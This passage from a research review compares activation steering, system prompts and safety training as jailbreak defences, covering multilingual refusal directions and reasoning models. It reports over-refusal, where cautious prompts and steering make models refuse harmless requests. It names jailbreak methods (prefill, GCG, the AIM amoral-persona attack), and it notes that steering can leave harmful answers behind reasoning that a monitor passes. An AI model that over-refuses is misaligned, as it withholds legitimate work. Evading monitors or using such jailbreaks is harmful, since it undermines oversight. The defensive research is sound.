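Safety training nearly matched the best results against both kinds of attack and lowered the MT-Bench score by only 0.1 points. The system prompts did the most damage because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests, much as Phi-3 Mini did when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a cautious system prompt. This reverses the pattern in AxBench and SteerScope. Unlike an instruction to mention a subject, an instruction to be suspicious restricts what the model will answer. Training can also do damage,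 though, as circuit breakers made two of three models much worse at mathematics.

KTS helped a little. At a strength of 0.75, it recovered half a point of the nearly two points lost to steering. According to the paper's abstract, the best combination prevents 44% of jailbreaks, but the drop in the reported figures, from 20.3% to 13.5%, is a reduction of about a third. Steering the original model only when a separate classifier flagged the prompt worked about as well as KTS and did not require training the steered model.

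### A successor that replaces part of the model

In 2026, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, took the idea further. They replace the MLP step of one layer with a transcoder, a network that computes the same output from a few active features out of many thousands. Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

- the model's failure to show the target behavior while steered
- the change in its answers to harmful requests while steered
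- the change in its outputs while not steered

They then freeze the transcoder and compute an ordinary steering direction among its features.

Steering the original Gemma 3 4B toward corrigibility with a difference in means raised the probability of the corrigible option from 77% to 80%, but it also raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 11% to 46%. When the model was steered with the transcoder in place, the probability was also 80%, and it answered 14% of the harmful requests. In Gemma 3 12B, steering without the transcoder raised the share of harmful requests answered from 11% to 33%, while the share with the transcoder was 12%. The harmful requests came from three datasets that Yu and colleagues had not used in training.

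This protects refusals far better than training only the vector to preserve them, as OPIUM does. With OPIUM, the 4B model still answered 39% of the harmful requests. But about half of the total gain in corrigibility in both Gemma models was there before any steering, so the replacement had partly learned the behavior itself. The main experiments also didn't measure knowledge or mathematics, and each transcoder was trained for one target behavior. KTS was less specialized, since the same trained model also tolerated a vector against sycophancy.

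### The case for steering

Developers can adjust the strength of steering continuously, which they can't do with a prompt. In SteerScope, this let them produce stronger behavior than the written prompt did. The effect of a prompt's wording is also hard to predict, since the fixed prompt was weaker than the written one in the 2B model but stronger in the 9B model. However, two findings by Wu and colleagues make adjustable strength less useful. Answers became less relevant with every increase in strength, for every steering method they tested, and at earlier layers the concept itself eventually faded.

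Steering also doesn't change the weights, so a developer can switch it off or use a different vector for each request. This is an advantage over full fine-tuning, but a system prompt is just as easy to change. The advantage over LoRA is small, because LoRA's additions can stay in a separate file. KTS and STR lose this advantage because they change the model before steering it. A company that releases a model's weights can't make anyone run the steering code, though it can write the steering into the weights. According to *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), that edit survives later fine-tuning, but the behavior can still weaken if the new training works against it.

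The most important safety argument for steering is that users can't countermand a vector by writing something, whereas text in a conversation can override a system prompt, as Heyman and Vandeputte point out. The prefill results support this argument, since the system prompts lowered the success rate by 2 to 4 points and steering at 0.75 lowered it by 18. However, the test used only 50 requests, so 18 points is nine requests, and steering at that strength ruined helpfulness. Safety training, which users can't delete either, lowered the rate by 14 points with almost no side effects. The system prompts also did better than steering against ordinary jailbreaks. An attacker doesn't need to remove the vector if other text can push the activations back, which is why GCG still succeeded about a fifth of the time against a steered Llama.

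Steering reduced sycophancy more than prompting did when Stickland and colleagues tested both on Llama 2. An anti-sycophancy vector helped more than an instruction to ignore answers suggested by the user.

A developer can combine steering with a system prompt. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, Gemma 2 9B followed formatting instructions 86% of the time with a prompt, 72% with the best steering method and 93% with a prompt and steering together. Gemma's text stayed equally coherent, but Mistral 7B's became less coherent. Adding mild steering to Stickland and colleagues' system prompts reduced ordinary jailbreaks by about another 1.5 points and slightly raised MT-Bench scores.

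### What each approach costs

Steering adds less computation at run time than a system prompt, but both add little. A model with 7 billion weights performs about 14 billion operations per token. Stickland and colleagues added a vector of 4,096 numbers at 21 layers, which takes about 86,000 additions per token, or 0.0006% of the total. With a 100-token system prompt, the attention step has 100 more tokens to process for every new token. In the same model, that takes 4 × 100 × 4,096 × 32 ≈ 52 million operations, or 0.4%. The model must also process the prompt itself, although a service can store the result and reuse it.

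| Approach | Work in advance | Added work per token |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Writing and testing | About 0.4% for 100 tokens |
| Difference in means | One pass over the examples, then a search for layer and strength | Almost none |
| A-PSR | Training for each behavior, then a choice of strength | Very little |
| LoRA | Training for each behavior | Very little, or none once merged into the weights |
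| Full fine-tuning | Training all the weights | None |
| KTS | One training run, then the same search | Almost none |
| STR | Training a transcoder for each behavior | Several percent |

STR is the exception in how much compute it takes to run. Its transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 features, and calculating them takes about three times as much compute as the MLP step the transcoder replaces.

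Examples are also cheap. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 each, so 144 cost under a cent. Testing takes more work, because a developer has to check safety and capability at many layers and strengths and repeat this for each new model. Raj's search covered about 120 settings per behavior. A system prompt also needs testing, but it has no layer or strength to choose, and it works on models whose activations the developer can't access.

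## Do the results hold for other languages, larger models and reasoning models?

The results hold in part. A safety direction computed from English text usually works in other languages too, though less well in languages that are rare in training data. A threshold set on English text may not fit any other language. In reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, steering has reduced harmful content in both the reasoning and the answer. The loss of capability varies widely, and one method that preserved mathematical ability in ordinary chat models caused large losses in reasoning models.

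### Refusal directions across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that refusal directions from different languages are often nearly parallel. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and computed a direction in each. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B cut the share of harmful requests the model answered to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

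A model can be less safe in some languages than in others even when its directions for them are parallel. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to weaker separation between the activations of harmful and harmless prompts outside English. That can't be the whole explanation, because by their measure Llama separated the two kinds of prompt better in Yoruba than in German, where it answered only 3.5% of the harmful requests.

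Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, so *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English direction to Qwen2.5-14B lowered the share of harmful requests the model answered from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. It roughly halved harmful answers in Bashkir and Tajik, as it had in Yoruba. At the layer used for steering, only the Belarusian direction was close to the English one, and the Bashkir direction was almost at a right angle to it.

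Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, report even less overlap for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. With r for the English direction and r′ for the direction in the other language, they measure

share retained = (r · r′) / (r · r)

This share equals the cosine similarity times the ratio of the two directions' lengths. It was below 10% for nearly every combination of language and model. The exception was Swahili in Llama, where it was 27% because the cosine similarity was 0.46 and the direction was 0.59 times as long as the English one.

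Part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues probably comes from the choice of prompts. Wang's group computed each direction only from harmful prompts that the model tended to refuse in that language, while Oppong and colleagues used harmful prompts whether or not the model would refuse them. The layer also matters, since Oppong's main figures all come from layer 16, and Ivanova found that the Bashkir direction is most similar to the English one at layers later than the one she steered. Oppong's group measured activations but didn't steer the models, so their results don't show that an English vector would fail in these languages.

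Researchers who measure safety gains in rare languages also need to check the quality of the text. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of refusal in African languages, warns that badly written answers can look like refusals. Steering could make this problem worse, since SteerScope found that steered answers lost more relevance and fluency in other languages than in English.

### An Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages

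The Assistant Axis varies more between languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated Lu and colleagues' extraction of the axis in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B, using translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. Cosine similarity to the English axis averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. The similarity between two separate runs was 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili, so sampling noise explains little of the difference between languages.

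The similarity is generally higher for languages that are more common on the web. It averaged 0.85 for languages with more than 1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive, and 0.58 for those with less than 0.1%. Chinese is an exception at 0.62. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and nobody checked the translations, so poor translation may partly explain the lower similarity in the rarer languages.

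Yoo and colleagues then tested steering against AIM, a jailbreak that assigns the model an amoral character, with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Steering toward the assistant lowered the share of clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23%. The English axis worked nearly as well as an axis from the language of the request, trailing it by 1.8 points at the mildest strength and working about equally well at high strength.

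The experiment didn't test knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. A judge model rated how broken each answer was, but the paper doesn't give those ratings. This is a serious gap, because the best result came at a strength of 0.75, which appears to be a relative dose. Steering that strongly could easily damage the text, and a meaningless answer counts as harmless.

### Why a direction can transfer when a threshold doesn't

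Activation capping raises a projection only when it falls below a minimum, so its effect depends on where a language's ordinary activations lie. Yoo and colleagues compared the default assistant's average projection in each language with the minimum that Lu and colleagues had set on English text. Only the English average was above it. In the other 30 languages, capping would change the model's default state, and the change would be largest in the least common languages.

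Suppose capping raises any projection below 5 to 5, and the default assistant projects to 6 in English and 3 in Swahili. Adding 2 to every projection would move both languages equally, to 8 and 5. Capping would leave English at 6 but raise Swahili to 5, even though nothing was wrong with the Swahili answer. This would happen even if the direction were identical in the two languages.

Nobody has yet shown whether such a change does harm, since Yoo and colleagues inferred it from projections and didn't test the cap in other languages. It might even help, because harmful answers in the rarer languages lay closer to the default state, so a smaller shift could reach them. But it would also constantly push ordinary answers, which capping is supposed to avoid.

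The findings on refusal and on the Assistant Axis conflict less than they seem to, for two reasons. First, the languages with nearly parallel refusal directions were mostly common ones, and common languages also have fairly similar Assistant Axes. Second, the two directions capture different things. Translation should largely preserve whether a request is harmful, but the way a bard or a ghost speaks may differ a lot between languages.

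A cosine similarity of 0.74 is also high enough for steering, because a push along the English axis moves an activation 74% as far along the other language's axis as along the English one. Two random directions in Qwen3-32B, whose activations have 5,120 numbers, would typically have a similarity of about 0.014, so even Swahili's 0.38 reflects a lot of shared structure.

The same threshold problem could affect conditional steering and AlphaSteer, which learn from sample prompts what harmless activations look like. If the sample is in English, harmless prompts in Bashkir may produce different activations and be steered toward refusal. Measuring over-refusal separately in each language would show whether this happens.

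### A multilingual mixture-of-experts model

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, offer another reason why safety can be uneven even when the direction is shared. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. In this mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and send each token through only six of them.

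Midway through the model, the direction from benign to harmful prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. Of the ten experts most associated with harm, English shared five to seven with each of these languages at that depth, but at most two at the last layer. The model seems to represent harm in much the same way in every language but to use different experts when it generates the refusal. If some of those experts had less safety training, refusals would fail in one language and not in another.

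Steering along the shared direction restored many of the missing refusals. Kompella and Mahajan added the direction at layer 10, at a relative dose of about 0.27, for every token generated in both the reasoning and the answer. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in Indian languages, with a 95% interval from 50% to 78%. It refused only 4% of benign requests, which is surprisingly few for steering that is always on. Steering along a random direction of the same length produced refusals about 13% of the time.

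They didn't measure how this affected fluency, but they did for two changes that involve no safety direction. Halving the output of the last attention step restored 54% of refusals and raised perplexity by 9%. Doubling the output of the last layer's experts more than doubled perplexity. In a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, amplifying the experts at the best setting raised refusals by 24 points, to 59%, and stronger settings made the text incoherent.

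### Harmful reasoning and harmful answers

A reasoning model can describe how to do something dangerous in its chain of thought and then refuse in its answer. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) scored the reasoning and the answer separately in 15 reasoning models, on 20 safety principles such as privacy and child safety. The reasoning was more harmful than the answer on average in every model, though by less than 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

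They then steered three small open models. For each principle k, the direction vₖ is the difference in means between safe and unsafe examples, scaled to length 1. Steering adds

α × (sum of vₖ over the principles for which h is closer to the unsafe average, by at least a set margin)

The table shows the number of unsafe results before and after steering. Each test used about 2,000 prompts, and those in the second test came from datasets that weren't used to compute the directions.

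| Model | Reasoning, first test | Answers, first test | Reasoning, second test | Answers, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on GSM8K, MMLU and BBH (a set of varied reasoning tasks). The smaller DeepSeek model kept its GSM8K score but lost more on BBH, and MiMo's safety gains came with a larger loss of capability.

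After steering, MiMo produced 161 unsafe answers on the first test but only 54 unsafe chains of thought, so at least 107 of the unsafe answers followed reasoning that the judges had passed. The totals before steering were consistent with no such cases. A developer who monitors the reasoning could therefore miss more harmful answers after steering than before.

Li and colleagues got their best results by adding the vectors once, at the last layer, while the model processed the prompt. If the vectors are added after that layer's computation, they can directly affect only the first generated token, so the size of the effect is surprising. Steering continuously over the first part of the output sometimes produced degenerate text. Steering on all 20 principles at once, without the relevance test, removed most of the benefit in the smaller DeepSeek model. These comparisons seem to use about 20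 prompts, since every reported rate is a multiple of 5%.

### Mathematics in reasoning models

*Self-Guard* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3 in reasoning mode. The method first adds a prompt that tells the model to be responsible. It then adds a vector equal to the average change this prompt makes to activations on harmful requests, so steering amplifies the prompt's effect. The paper also tested the prompt alone, which shows how much the vector contributes.

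HarmBench contains harmful requests, and WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks. Lower scores are better on both. AIME is a competition for strong high school students. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.8 | 44.3 | 89.6 | 73.3 |
| with prompt | 12.0 | 16.9 | 89.8 | 70.0 |
| with Self-Guard | 4.8 | 12.9 | 90.6 | 66.7 |
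| with AlphaSteer | 39.5 | 43.9 | 73.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.5 | 40.3 | 92.2 | 73.3 |
| with prompt | 10.5 | 10.4 | 91.0 | 73.3 |
| with Self-Guard | 5.0 | 8.0 | 90.2 | 73.3 |
| with AlphaSteer | 36.3 | 44.6 | 65.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.0 | 33.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| with prompt | 6.8 | 6.3 | 94.2 | 76.7 |
| with Self-Guard | 3.0 | 4.8 | 92.8 | 73.3 |
| with AlphaSteer | 30.8 | 27.7 | 73.4 | 23.3 |

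The prompt produced most of the improvement, and the vector added the rest. MATH scores changed by at most 2 points. AIME has only 30 questions, so the largest drop with Self-Guard amounts to two questions and could be chance.

AlphaSteer gave little protection here and cut AIME scores by 50 points or more, although it had barely affected mathematics in three ordinary chat models. The length of the reasoning is a more likely cause than careless testing of a rival's method, since four of the people behind Self-Guard also worked on AlphaSteer. Sheng and colleagues fit AlphaSteer's matrix to the activation at the last token of each benign prompt. A reasoning model then writes thousands of tokens whose activations may be quite different. If the matrix also acts on those, it can add an unwanted push at each one.

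The main results of these two studies don't include coding performance or the length of the models' reasoning. Zheng and colleagues list the coding test HumanEval among their benchmarks but don't report a score for it alongside the others. Reasoning length matters because a steered model could keep its accuracy by reasoning for twice as long, which would roughly double the computation needed for each answer.

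The steered model couldn't use tools in any of these experiments. Small losses in capability could matter much more for an agent, which has to get many steps right in a row. If steering lowered the chance of completing each step correctly from 99.5% to 99%, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error would fall from 61% to 37%.

### From small models to the strongest ones

In the Qwen3 results, larger models gained fewer points from steering because the prompt alone had already made them safer. On HarmBench, the vector lowered the failure rate by 7.2 points in the 4B model, 5.5 in the 8B and 3.8 in the 14B. But it removed a similar share of the failures that remained with the prompt (60%, 52% and 56%). On WildJailbreak, that share was 23% or 24% in all three models. If the pattern continued, steering would still remove the same share of failures in the strongest models, but they would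 have few failures left to remove. Three sizes from one family are weak evidence for a prediction about far larger models.

The loss in capability may not shrink at the same rate as the gain in safety. Steering made Vicuna-13B less helpful even when there were almost no harmful answers left to prevent, and Auto Steer's accuracy loss was only about a third smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 8-billion one.

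Experiments on the 2B to 9B models of 2024 are therefore a fair guide to what can go wrong in the strongest models of late 2026, but they don't reliably predict how severe the problems will be. Always-on steering has damaged models of many sizes from several companies, and there is no obvious reason why scale alone would prevent this. The size of the effects depends on how often the unsteered model fails, where its ordinary activations lie and how long it reasons, all of which have changed since 2024. AlphaSteer's losses in Qwen3 show that a result can transfer poorly even between models of similar size.

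Outside researchers can't test whether the results hold for closed models, because steering requires access to a model's activations. Li and colleagues, for example, could score the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 but could steer only models with public weights.
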